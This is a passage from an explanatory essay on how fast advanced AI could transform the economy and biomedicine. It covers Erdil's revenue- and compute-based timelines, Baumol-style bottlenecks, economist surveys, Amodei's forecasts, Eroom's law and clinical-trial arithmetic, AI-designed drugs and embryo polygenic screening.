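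In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) tried to use sales figures to estimate when the transformation would happen. He first estimated what the world pays for work that people can do remotely. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

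Erdil then estimated when Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would have revenue of $20 trillion a year. Assuming exponential growth, he got seven to eight years. But Nvidia's revenue had grown in nearly a straight line since early 2023, with each quarter adding about $20 billion to the yearly rate, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil thought the straight-line projection was far too pessimistic, but he expected some slowdown. On his preferred path, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He gave the full automation of remote work a 30% chance within ten years and put his median at about 20 years, or 2045.

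Nvidia has since reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, or $463 billion at a yearly rate. The table compares this with both of Erdil's curves, starting from Nvidia's revenue of $39.3 billion in the quarter to January 2025, the last quarter before he wrote.

| Path from January 2025 | Yearly rate in October 2026 | Reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, adding $80 billion a year | $297 billion | about 2273 |
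| Exponential, arriving in 7.5 years | $486 billion | 2032 |
| Actual revenue | $463 billion | not yet known |

Revenue has stayed close to the exponential curve and is far above Erdil's straight line. Over the latest year, annualized revenue rose by an average of $59 billion each quarter, almost three times the increase in Erdil's line. If it kept rising by that amount, it would reach $20 trillion in about 2110, instead of 2273 on Erdil's line. If it kept growing at its latest rate of 103% a year, it would reach that level in early 2032.

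Nvidia's year-on-year revenue growth slowed to 56% in the quarter to July 2025, as Erdil expected, but then rose to 103% by October 2026. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling of revenue, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If that slowdown starts now, after a doubling that took one year, revenue reaches $20 trillion in about 2046, so Erdil's median is still possible. But he gave a 30% chance to automation within ten years. A forecaster who started from that estimate, and thought the recent growth was twice as likely if automation is coming within ten years as if it isn't, should raise the chance to 46%. Her median would then be only slightly later than 2035.

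A smaller adjustment may be warranted because Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on chips, not what they earn from AI, and much of that spending is a bet on future demand. Mint's *The AI boom now runs on debt* (2026) reports an IMF finding that weaker AI companies have received roughly $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt financing from larger firms, through 14 deals since 2023. When a chipmaker finances its own customers, they pay for some of its chips with money it gave them.

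Erdil compared AI's growth to the internet boom. Internet companies' revenue roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but adjusted for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. That revenue was about 2% of the world economy when growth slowed, while Nvidia's is now about 0.4%. AI could therefore grow several times larger before slowing in the same way, and still be far from doing all remote work.

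The $20 trillion threshold is a bigger weakness, because it assumes that AI will cost about as much as the workers it replaces. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, spending on it would be $2 trillion, which even linear growth at Nvidia's current pace would reach in 2033. Revenue could also pass $20 trillion without full automation if people bought large amounts of AI for new purposes. The extrapolation is better evidence that AI spending can keep growing quickly than it is of when AI will replace remote workers.

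### Comparing chips with brains

Erdil's other calculation compares the computing power of AI chips with that of people. Because of Moravec's paradox, he expects AI's advantage to shrink as it takes on tasks that human brains do well. Computers are perhaps a thousand times faster than people at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks such as compiling a research report. He therefore assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces.

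Erdil estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to 8 × 10²⁴ for eight billion people. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²¹, equivalent to four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations a second in 20 years, more than ten times humanity's total. Erdil thinks it is reasonable to expect AI's work to become more important to the economy than people's at that point.

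This date also depends on a slowdown. If the computing power available to run AI grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the number of chips to grow, it would match all human brains in 2033 and reach Erdil's 10²⁶ in early 2036. A tenfold error in his figure for the brain would move these dates by only two and a half years. Most people don't do remote work, so replacing those who do should take less computing power than all human brains combined. But $10 trillion a year is nearly a tenth of the world economy, and investors will spend that much only if AI is already earning a great deal.

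Erdil also doubts that AI research could accelerate on its own in a data centre, for reasons similar to those discussed above. He expects the main acceleration to come after AI has automated much of the economy, when the extra output can pay for more chips, factories and power stations. In his view, slow diffusion would therefore delay later AI development as well as AI's effects on the economy.

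### When the remaining tasks set the pace

An economy can grow slowly even when some of its parts improve very fast. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Mozart's time, although factories have become much more productive. Orchestras and quartets still have to raise wages to keep musicians from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Over time, the sectors that improve slowly take a larger share of spending and have more influence on overall growth.

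Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. They showed that if doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing less of another, the essential tasks that are hardest to improve will limit growth, even after machines do most of the others. Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links, because strengthening the other links in a chain doesn't make the chain stronger.

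Suppose a firm needs every task in fixed proportions, its workers are split equally among 100 tasks, and AI starts doing 90 of them at no cost. Output doesn't rise on the first day, because the other ten tasks still have the same workers. It rises only as the workers who did the 90 tasks move to the other ten. Once everyone has moved, those ten tasks have ten times as many workers, so output is ten times as high and can't rise further without more automation.

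If the transition to AI raises output tenfold over 30 years, output grows by 10^(1/30) − 1, or about 8% a year. This would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is far below the 30% that economists call explosive growth. At 30% a year, output would grow tenfold in under nine years. Retraining workers could take longer than installing the software, because nurses, electricians and judges need years of training.

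Fixed proportions are the most restrictive assumption. More generally, if a share *r* of tasks remains and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is *σ*, which is below 1, output eventually rises by a factor of

(1/*r*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

The table shows the result when 10% of tasks remain and the rest are free and unlimited.

| Elasticity | Output before workers move | Output after they move |
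|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | Unchanged | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

With even slightly more flexibility, the gain would be much larger and some of it would come sooner. A hospital with unlimited free software can't replace its nurses with it, but better scheduling might let each nurse care for more patients. Economists have little evidence on the elasticity with advanced AI, because no past technology made 90% of tasks free in a few years.

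### What firms and workers have done so far

Most firms now use AI, but few report large gains from it. McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries (Arab News, *The long road to a post-AI world*, 2026) found that almost nine in ten firms use AI, but only 37% see any effect on earnings, the same as a year earlier (Mint). Only 6% attribute at least 5% of their operating profit to AI, according to Onedio. About three-quarters of the firms with strong results had redesigned how they work, compared with about a quarter of the others.

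This fits the example of the electric factories, but the survey doesn't establish that redesign caused the profits, since firms already profiting from AI have more reason to redesign. The unchanged 37% is also a weak measure of progress, because a firm whose gains tripled during the year would count the same in both surveys.

Many people use generative AI, but only for a small share of their working time. Narayanan reports in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, that 40% of American adults use it and that these users spend 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours on it.

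Sales of AI have grown much faster than its measured benefits. Mint reports that OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue had reached nearly $50 billion in September 2026, up from $20 billion in January, although a figure circulating a few weeks earlier was $20 billion higher. Adding the more than $65 billion reported for Anthropic in August brings the total to about $115 billion a year, or 0.6% of Erdil's $20 trillion. If that total doubled every six months, as OpenAI's revenue has recently, it would reach $20 trillion in 2030. Few companies have kept up such growth for long, but customers don't appear to be holding back, based on these figures.

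The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, and in August 2026 they put the gap at 19%. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it wasn't clearly linked to whether employers had adopted AI. Another study found that the overall mix of occupations in the United States had hardly changed. AI may be reducing young people's employment in some jobs, but there is no sign yet of workers moving between occupations on the scale of the tenfold example.

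Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary more than tenfold, mainly because economists disagree about how many tasks it can profitably take over. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year and Aghion and Simon Bunel's range of 0.5 to 1.3 points. Both are based on what AI could do around 2024, so they are poor guides to the effects of a system that can do most jobs.

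### What economists expect from rapid progress

Karger and colleagues surveyed people from October 2025 to February 2026 about how highly capable AI would affect economic growth. Respondents included 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, and 38 superforecasters. In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably. The scenario describes only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly firms would adopt it.

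| Group | Expected growth, 2045–2049 | Growth in the rapid scenario | 80% interval in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |

The figures are medians for yearly American GDP growth. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, but even if it happened, they expected growth no faster than in the decades after the Second World War. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half the fall.

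These forecasts imply very slow diffusion, severe bottlenecks or both. After 20 years, an economy that grows at 3.5% a year is only 21% larger than one that grows at 2.5%. At 3.5%, output takes 67 years to rise tenfold, so the tenfold gain from automating 90% of tasks would not be complete until 2097, even if AI caused all the growth after 2030. Economists may doubt that firms will trust AI with most tasks. They may also have found the scenario hard to imagine and stayed close to historical growth rates.

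The survey is weak evidence of what the whole profession thinks. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and kept answers from 121, and the economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited. When the researchers reweighted the economists' answers for experience and region, the results changed little, but this reweighting can't correct for a greater interest in AI among those who replied.

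The surveyed experts' long-run forecasts differed more because they disagreed about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Better evidence about AI's progress will therefore not settle the argument about growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have estimated a roughly 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour, while few of the surveyed economists expected anything like it by 2050.

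### Could AI skip the wait?

People who expect a fast transformation reply that AI could change the economy before existing firms adapt to it. An illustrator may need years to master new software, but a client who used to hire her can switch to an image generator in an afternoon. Similarly, an old insurance company might take 20 years to reorganise around AI, but a new one could be run mostly by AI from the start, undercut the old company and take its customers.

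New firms still need customers, licences and often buildings. Online shops have large advantages over ordinary ones, yet three decades after Amazon's founding they make only about a sixth of American retail sales. Firms that sell only software, text or advice could grow much faster, as OpenAI has. Narayanan answers that a world where AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be dystopian, and he wants governments to prevent it. His argument is a reason to slow the process down, but it doesn't show that the process would be slow if governments allowed it.

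AI can also spread through devices that people already have. Electrification required power stations, cables and motors, but a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is released. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people can have instant access to a tool without integrating it into their work, according to the summary in daily.dev's *a guide to understanding ai as normal technology*. The figures on working hours support them. Existing devices can take years off the early stages of adoption, but they do much less to speed up the redesign of jobs and firms.

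The most consequential reply is that an AI able to do every task leaves no human bottleneck. Dario Amodei made this point in June 2026, in remarks quoted in the *ai boom archive*. When AI does 90% of a job, he said, people become ten times more productive in the other 10%, but eventually the automated share gets close to 100%. In the example with fixed proportions, automating 90% of tasks limits output to ten times its original level, automating 99% raises the limit to a hundred times, and automating 99.9% raises it to a thousand. Fewer workers would also need to retrain, because AI could do the new jobs too. AI could also redesign the firm, connect its old computer systems and write its new procedures, which is much of the work that made earlier transitions slow.

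Capable AI could help reorganise the work itself, which electric motors could not do in factories. This is a strong objection to the comparison with electricity for office work, but a weaker one wherever progress depends on something other than labour. Builders need land and permits, new medicines need clinical trials, and robots still can't do most skilled manual work. The law also requires a person to make some decisions, and people may go on preferring human teachers, carers or judges. If these activities make up a tenth of the economy and nothing can replace them, growth will slow again once AI has transformed the rest.

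## Why has biomedical progress been slow, and can AI speed it up?

Biomedical research is slow mainly because most treatments fail when doctors try them on people, and each attempt takes years. AI could reduce the number of failures, and may have begun to. It can do much less about the time a body takes to respond to a treatment. Whether advanced biotechnology would follow advanced AI within a few years or only after decades depends largely on how many attempts are needed and how long each one must take.

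### A patient in 2010

Francis Collins led the US health department's part of the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all of human DNA. In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999), he imagined a visit to the doctor in 2010. The patient, John, is a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol whose father died at 48. Fifteen genetic tests show that John has a 70% lifetime risk of coronary artery disease and a 40% risk of lung cancer. His doctor uses his genes to choose drugs that bring his heart risk down to normal, and John quits smoking because of his lung cancer risk.

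In the real 2010, a doctor would probably have given a young man like John advice about smoking and perhaps a statin, and would not have needed his DNA for either. Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, called the consequences for clinical medicine "modest" and admitted that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. He also judged that six other predictions he had made around 2000 had all come true, with caveats. But those predictions were much easier to meet, because none of them required anyone's health to improve. They included genetic tests for a dozen conditions, a ban on genetic discrimination in the United States, and continuing inequality in access to genetic medicine.

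Meanwhile, laboratory technology improved. The cost of sequencing DNA fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. Several laboratories had spent years and an estimated $50 million to identify the cystic fibrosis gene by 1989. In 2010, Collins thought that a good graduate student could do the same in a few days.

*Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true* (Joyner and Paneth, 2019) concluded that the forecasts of 1999 had failed. This is too harsh for cancer and rare diseases, where doctors now often use DNA to choose a drug or make a diagnosis, but fair for the common diseases that worried John. Those diseases each depend on many genes with small effects, and Collins had warned in his lecture that separating these effects would be a "formidable task". Doctors can now estimate heart risk from thousands of genetic variants at once, but few do so routinely. The prediction that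 John would stop smoking was also optimistic. Gareth Hollands and colleagues pooled 18 studies in 2016 and found no sign that people changed their habits after learning their genetic risks.

At the time, the US government's Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention replied to Collins that there was little investment in the studies his scenario would need. Reading genes later became cheap, but learning what to do with that information still required following large numbers of people for years.

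### Fifty years of gene therapy

In 1972 Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin proposed treating inherited diseases by giving patients working copies of faulty genes, though they opposed trying it on people until researchers understood more. American doctors began the first approved trial in 1990, with a four-year-old girl who had an inherited immune deficiency. She kept taking a conventional drug during the trial, so it was hard to tell how much the new gene helped.

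In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died of a violent immune reaction four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a virus carrying a gene meant for his liver. Regulators halted the university's gene therapy trials, and much of the field lost its funding. Around the same time, doctors in Paris used a different virus to restore the immune systems of several babies, but some of the children later developed leukaemia because the inserted gene had switched on a cancer gene beside it. The first two cases took about two and a half years to appear, so although a cleverer researcher might have suspected the danger, nobody could have measured it in children any sooner.

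China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, and European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, 40 years after Friedmann and Roblin's proposal. American regulators first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness, in 2017.

In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor designed to correct his specific mutation. His disease, like Gelsinger's, makes ammonia build up in the blood. Tiny droplets of fat, rather than a virus, carried the editor to his liver. The team designed, made and tested the treatment in about six months. KJ improved, but one case without a comparison group can't show how well the method works in general. Gene therapy took half a century to develop, but once a general method existed, researchers could adapt it to a new mutation in months.

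### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues named a pattern that people in the drug industry had worried about for decades. They counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year and divided by the industry's spending on research and development, in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. From 1950 to 2010 the result halved about every nine years. Computer chips had improved exponentially over the same period, a trend known as Moore's law, so Scannell and his colleagues spelled "Moore" backwards and called theirs Eroom's law. After *t* years, a dollar of research buys

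2^(−*t*/9)

times as many drugs as it did at the start. Over 60 years, that is a fall of about a hundredfold. The number of approvals did not fall. As Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, explains, it stayed at around 20 to 30 a year while spending rose.

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes for the decline in the efficiency of drug development. First, new drugs have to compete with old ones that still work and have become cheap. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a songwriter would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles' songs and people could have those for free. Second, regulators became more cautious after each safety disaster and rarely relaxed the rules later. Third, companies added staff and projects because their rivals did, even when this brought few extra drugs. Fourth, companies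 put too much faith in molecular biology and in testing huge numbers of compounds by machine, and gave up older methods that had worked better.

Scannell now gives most weight to competition from old drugs. Generic medicines made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today. Companies have therefore moved to diseases that still lack good treatments, such as advanced Alzheimer's. For most of these diseases, animal and laboratory tests predict poorly how people will respond. He thinks researchers have enough ideas but lack a cheap way to find out which ones are good.

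A simple example shows why a test's accuracy matters more than its speed. Suppose one compound in 100 would work in patients, and a laboratory test selects 90% of the compounds that work but also 10% of those that don't. Of every 10,000 compounds, it selects 90 good ones and 990 bad ones, so only 8% of those it sends to human trials will succeed. A machine that runs the same test on a hundred times as many compounds will select a hundred times as many, but still only 8% will succeed. A better test that still selects 90% of the good compounds but only 1% of the bad ones would raise the success rate to 48%.

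The decline stopped around 2010. Yearly approvals have roughly doubled since then, and BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) counts 46 new molecular entities and 10 new biologics in 2025. If Eroom's law had continued for those 15 years, a dollar would buy less than a third as many drugs as it did in 2010. *The endless frontier?* reviews a hopeful explanation, that companies needed time to learn how to use genomics. It also points to cancer research, where biological markers now help doctors match drugs to patients.

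But the recovery is smaller than it looks from the count of approvals. Scannell notes that companies have turned to rare diseases, so each new drug helps fewer people. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion and finds no convincing sign of a lasting turnaround through 2023. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that the average cost for large companies rose from $2.2 billion in 2024 to $2.7 billion in 2025. It also found that these companies' expected return on research reached 7.0%, but would have been only 2.9% without the new obesity and diabetes drugs.

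These cost figures depend heavily on the sample. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares a study of mostly small and mid-sized companies, which found a median cost of $985 million per drug, with a study of ten large companies, which found an average of about $2.8 billion. A change over a year or two is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

### Where the years go

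The table follows a typical drug from the first idea to approval. The trial and review figures come from a study of drug programmes between 2011 and 2020 by the industry group BIO and its partners. The other figures come from a 2010 model by Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly. Costs are per approved drug and include spending on failures. They exclude the return investors could have earned elsewhere, which would roughly double the total.

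| Stage | Length in years | Chance of passing | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: choosing a target in the body and designing a molecule | 4.5 | 51% | $219 million |
| Safety tests in animals and cells | 1.0 | 69% | $62 million |
| Phase I: mainly safety, in tens of people | 2.3 | 52% | $128 million |
| Phase II: signs that it works, often in a few hundred patients | 3.6 | 29% | $185 million |
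| Phase III: proof, often in thousands of patients | 3.3 | 58% | $235 million |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 | 91% | $44 million |

Developing a drug takes about 16 years in total, slightly longer than the usual estimate of 10 to 15 years, which *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* repeats. Only about 8% of drugs that enter Phase I trials are approved.

Discovery is the stage that depends most on thinking, although chemists still have to make the molecules and test them on cells. Animal safety studies often last six to nine months because some damage appears only after long exposure. In Phases II and III, doctors have to find willing patients, treat them and see whether they get better. Some of the time between stages goes on raising money, analysing results and planning the next trial, and AI could shorten all of these. But IQVIA Institute's *Global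 R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the average gap between trials lengthened by three months in 2025, and that trials also took longer.

Safety testing also requires trials of a minimum size. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, doctors can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 3 in *n* people. Ruling out a side effect that affects one person in 1,000 therefore requires testing the drug on about 3,000 people, however good the drug is.

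### When biology moved quickly

Biology has also sometimes advanced surprisingly fast. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. In 2012, researchers showed that CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, could be used to cut DNA at a place of their choice. British regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease 11 years later, in November 2023.

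AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. In 2021 the company released predictions for nearly every human protein. Structural biologists had often spent years working out the shape of just one. But the problem suited AI unusually well. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that DeepMind could train on a large public collection of protein structures, knew exactly what kind of answer it wanted, and could check its predictions against experiments. No comparable collection exists for cancer, which is more than 200 different diseases.

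COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that medicine can move faster when it has to. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all the time in between. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies ran stages of testing side by side. They also built on many years of research into messenger RNA and related viruses. Pfizer's main trial finished quickly because the disease was spreading fast. Among about 43,000 people, 170 caught it in under four months, only eight of whom had received the vaccine.

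### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei, who worked in biology before he led Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. That period would begin once AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He imagines AI doing the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to carry them out.

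He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. CRISPR and messenger RNA vaccines are examples. He thinks more talent could produce such discoveries ten times as fast, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come years earlier. Biologists first saw CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

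Amodei lists five limits that intelligence can't simply overcome: the speed at which cells and animals work; missing data; systems that are too complex or chaotic to predict; the laws, ethics and habits that restrict researchers; and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by developing cell models that replace slow animal experiments. But he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because experiments still have to be done in sequence.

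His argument about discoveries is plausible, though hindsight probably makes old discoveries look easier than they were. His argument about turning discoveries into treatments is weaker. If CRISPR's 11-year delay were typical, discoveries made in 2030 would reach patients around 2041, however many there were. His timeline of five to ten years therefore also requires much faster testing. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a very good drug could go from start to finish in about a year.

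### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if a drug is certain to work, its trial needs patients, time for side effects to appear, and a result that regulators accept. Teslo gives osteoporosis as an example. Tests in rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs so well that 84% of Phase III trials succeed. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development, because a trial costs $500 million to $1 billion and has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years until enough of them break a bone. Cheap osteoporosis drugs that work already exist, so Scannell's Beatles problem may explain some of the companies' reluctance to develop new ones.

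Amodei is right that the size of a drug's effect matters, and statisticians can calculate how much. Let *h* be the rate of illness among people who take the drug, divided by the rate among those who don't. A trial with two equal groups, and the usual standards of evidence, needs about

42 / (ln *h*)²

cases of illness before it can reliably show a difference. A drug that prevents 20% of cases needs about 840, while one that prevents half needs about 87. Suppose a trial has 10,000 people and 1% of the untreated group fall ill each year. The weaker drug's trial would take more than nine years to collect enough cases, and the stronger drug's about 14 months.

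Teslo's claim that a trial's length is largely independent of the drug's quality is therefore too strong. But a large effect doesn't shorten a trial when the illness takes decades to appear, or when a rare side effect shows up only after several years, as leukaemia did in the Paris children. Doctors can sometimes measure an early sign instead, such as bone density in place of fractures. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted in osteoporosis trials. It was slow mainly because companies kept their trial data separate and few wanted to pay for something their rivals could also use.

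### Can AI learn enough about the body?

Scannell expects AI to help drug discovery but not revolutionize it, at least in the near term. AI is best at chemistry, which already improved enormously while drug discovery became less productive (Eroom's law). To predict whether a drug will help a patient, an AI would need good data about the disease, and the laboratory models that mislead researchers now would also produce misleading training data.

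Transformer quotes a similar complaint from Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who has written about the industry for more than 20 years. He says companies have "piles and piles of data" but don't know how to clean and categorise it, or whether anyone can. Transformer adds that measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't watch the same tumour cells evolve.

These objections apply fully to AI that only finds patterns in existing data, which was most of what companies used when Scannell wrote. They apply less to Amodei's virtual biologist, which could decide what data was missing and order the experiments, though it would still have to wait for results. Marcus quotes David Ricks, Eli Lilly's chief executive, as saying that current models are "not particularly good" at solving biology or chemistry questions. That judgment may soon be out of date, since models improved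 much faster than expected in mathematics. Drug researchers' doubts about human data will probably last longer, because more computing power doesn't increase the number of patients available to study.

### Drugs that AI helped to design

Transformer reported in 2026 that no drug labelled as an AI discovery had yet reached the market. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is among the best-known candidates because AI helped to choose both the target and the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but the evidence is weak because the two groups had only 18 and 17 people. By comparison, the main trials of nintedanib,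 an older drug for the same disease, followed 1,066 people for a year.

Another drug, a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, has gone further. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda announced that it had succeeded in two Phase III trials. Its designers relied heavily on computer simulation of molecules, with some machine learning, so it's debatable whether it counts as AI-designed. Its target was also already well established, because a rival pill that acts on the same protein had been on sale since 2022. Other candidates have failed. In May 2025 Recursion, an AI drug company, dropped its treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up didn't confirm the early signs of benefit.

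*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that among small drug companies, 75% of programmes that used AI passed Phase I, a substantially higher rate than for similar programmes without it. In Phase II, the two groups did about equally well. The sample was small, and there were too few Phase III results to compare.

Scannell's argument would predict this pattern. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and good chemistry can improve both. Companies usually find out in Phase II whether acting on the target helps patients, and Roland notes that most of the programmes used AI to design molecules for targets biologists already knew.

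A higher Phase I success rate would still help. If AI raised it from 52% to 75% and changed nothing else, a drug's overall chance of approval would rise from 8% to 11%, and a company would need about nine candidates for each approval instead of 13. *Must AI cure cancer?* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of a similar gain, from 6% historically to about 10% for AI-developed drugs. Doubling only the Phase II success rate would raise the overall chance from 8% to 16%.

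### Virtual cells and automated laboratories

Several groups are trying to improve those odds with virtual cells, AI models that predict how a cell's gene activity will change if a researcher switches off a gene or adds a drug. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models and found that none beat very simple rules, such as predicting the effect of changing two genes by adding up the effects of changing each one alone.

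Researchers at the company Shift Bioscience replied later that year that the usual scoring methods were to blame, and that some models did beat simple rules under better methods. Others have concentrated on collecting data, and one dataset released in 2025 records how 100 million cancer cells responded to about 380 drugs, each at three doses. The disagreement over scoring suggests that virtual cells are at an early stage, since researchers would be unlikely to argue about it if the models were clearly useful. Even a perfect virtual cell would leave out the immune system, the liver and everything else that distinguishes a patient from a dish of cells.

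Automated laboratories can supply data faster when experiments are short, but they can't shorten a study that follows monkeys over their whole lives. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory to test about 36,000 chemical mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Each test took hours and needed no animals. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company working on ageing, told Transformer that robots still struggle with most laboratory work, which involves many small adjustments by hand.

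### If discovery took no time at all

A hypothetical programme takes ten years: three for discovery, one for animal tests, five for human trials and one for review. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the programme would still take seven years, a reduction of only 30%.

But most hard diseases take several attempts, and each may depend on what doctors learned from the last. The table compares a disease that takes three attempts in a row with one that AI solves on the first attempt.

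| Change | Three attempts | Right first time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 10 years |
| Instant discovery | 21 years | 7 years |
| Instant discovery, with trials and review twice as fast | 12 years | 4 years |

Avoiding two failures saves more time than making discovery instantaneous. Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano modelled the industry's costs in 2021 and similarly found that better decisions about which compounds to test mattered more than doing the work faster or more cheaply.

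Governments can shorten the later stages too. In 2025 the FDA began offering some companies reviews in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve, which would take most of a year off the example. It also proposed letting developers of personalised treatments such as KJ's use evidence from a few patients with different mutations. Teslo wants the United States to copy Australia, where companies can start most early trials once an ethics committee approves them, without also waiting for the regulator. People in the industry told her that this gets drugs to the first volunteers about twice as fast.

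Ten programmes that take ten years each, run one after another, fill a century. If each had to wait for the last, Amodei's forecast would require all ten to fit into ten years, so each would have to take a year. That may be possible for infections and some genetic diseases, where a strong treatment shows its effect within months. It is much less likely for preventing Alzheimer's, which develops over decades, and least likely for slowing ageing.

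Yet even if each attempt took seven years, 200 years would leave time for 28 in a row. Slow trials can therefore explain a wait of several decades, but a wait of several centuries would require either a very long run of failures or treatments whose effects take a generation to appear.

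## How soon could genetic enhancement, longer lives or brain emulation transform society?

Parents can already buy a weak form of genetic enhancement. Nobody has yet shown that a treatment makes people live longer by slowing ageing, and the most complex adult brain scientists have mapped completely is a fruit fly's. Faster research can't shorten the time enhanced children would take to grow up, or the time longer-lived people would take to reach 120. Brain emulation is the furthest of the three from working, though an emulated brain could be copied as soon as it worked.

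### Choosing between embryos

Intelligence, like height, depends partly on thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results, then add up the effects of each person's variants to give a polygenic score. Fertility clinics can score embryos too. As *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* explains, staff remove a few cells from the outer layer of an embryo five to seven days after fertilisation and read their DNA. The parents can then choose to have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

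The average gain in IQ points, compared with picking an embryo at random, is roughly

*k* × 15 × *r* / √2

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *r*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula divides by √2 because siblings' scores differ less than strangers' do. The number *k* is how many standard deviations the best of several embryos usually scores above their average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for 1,000.

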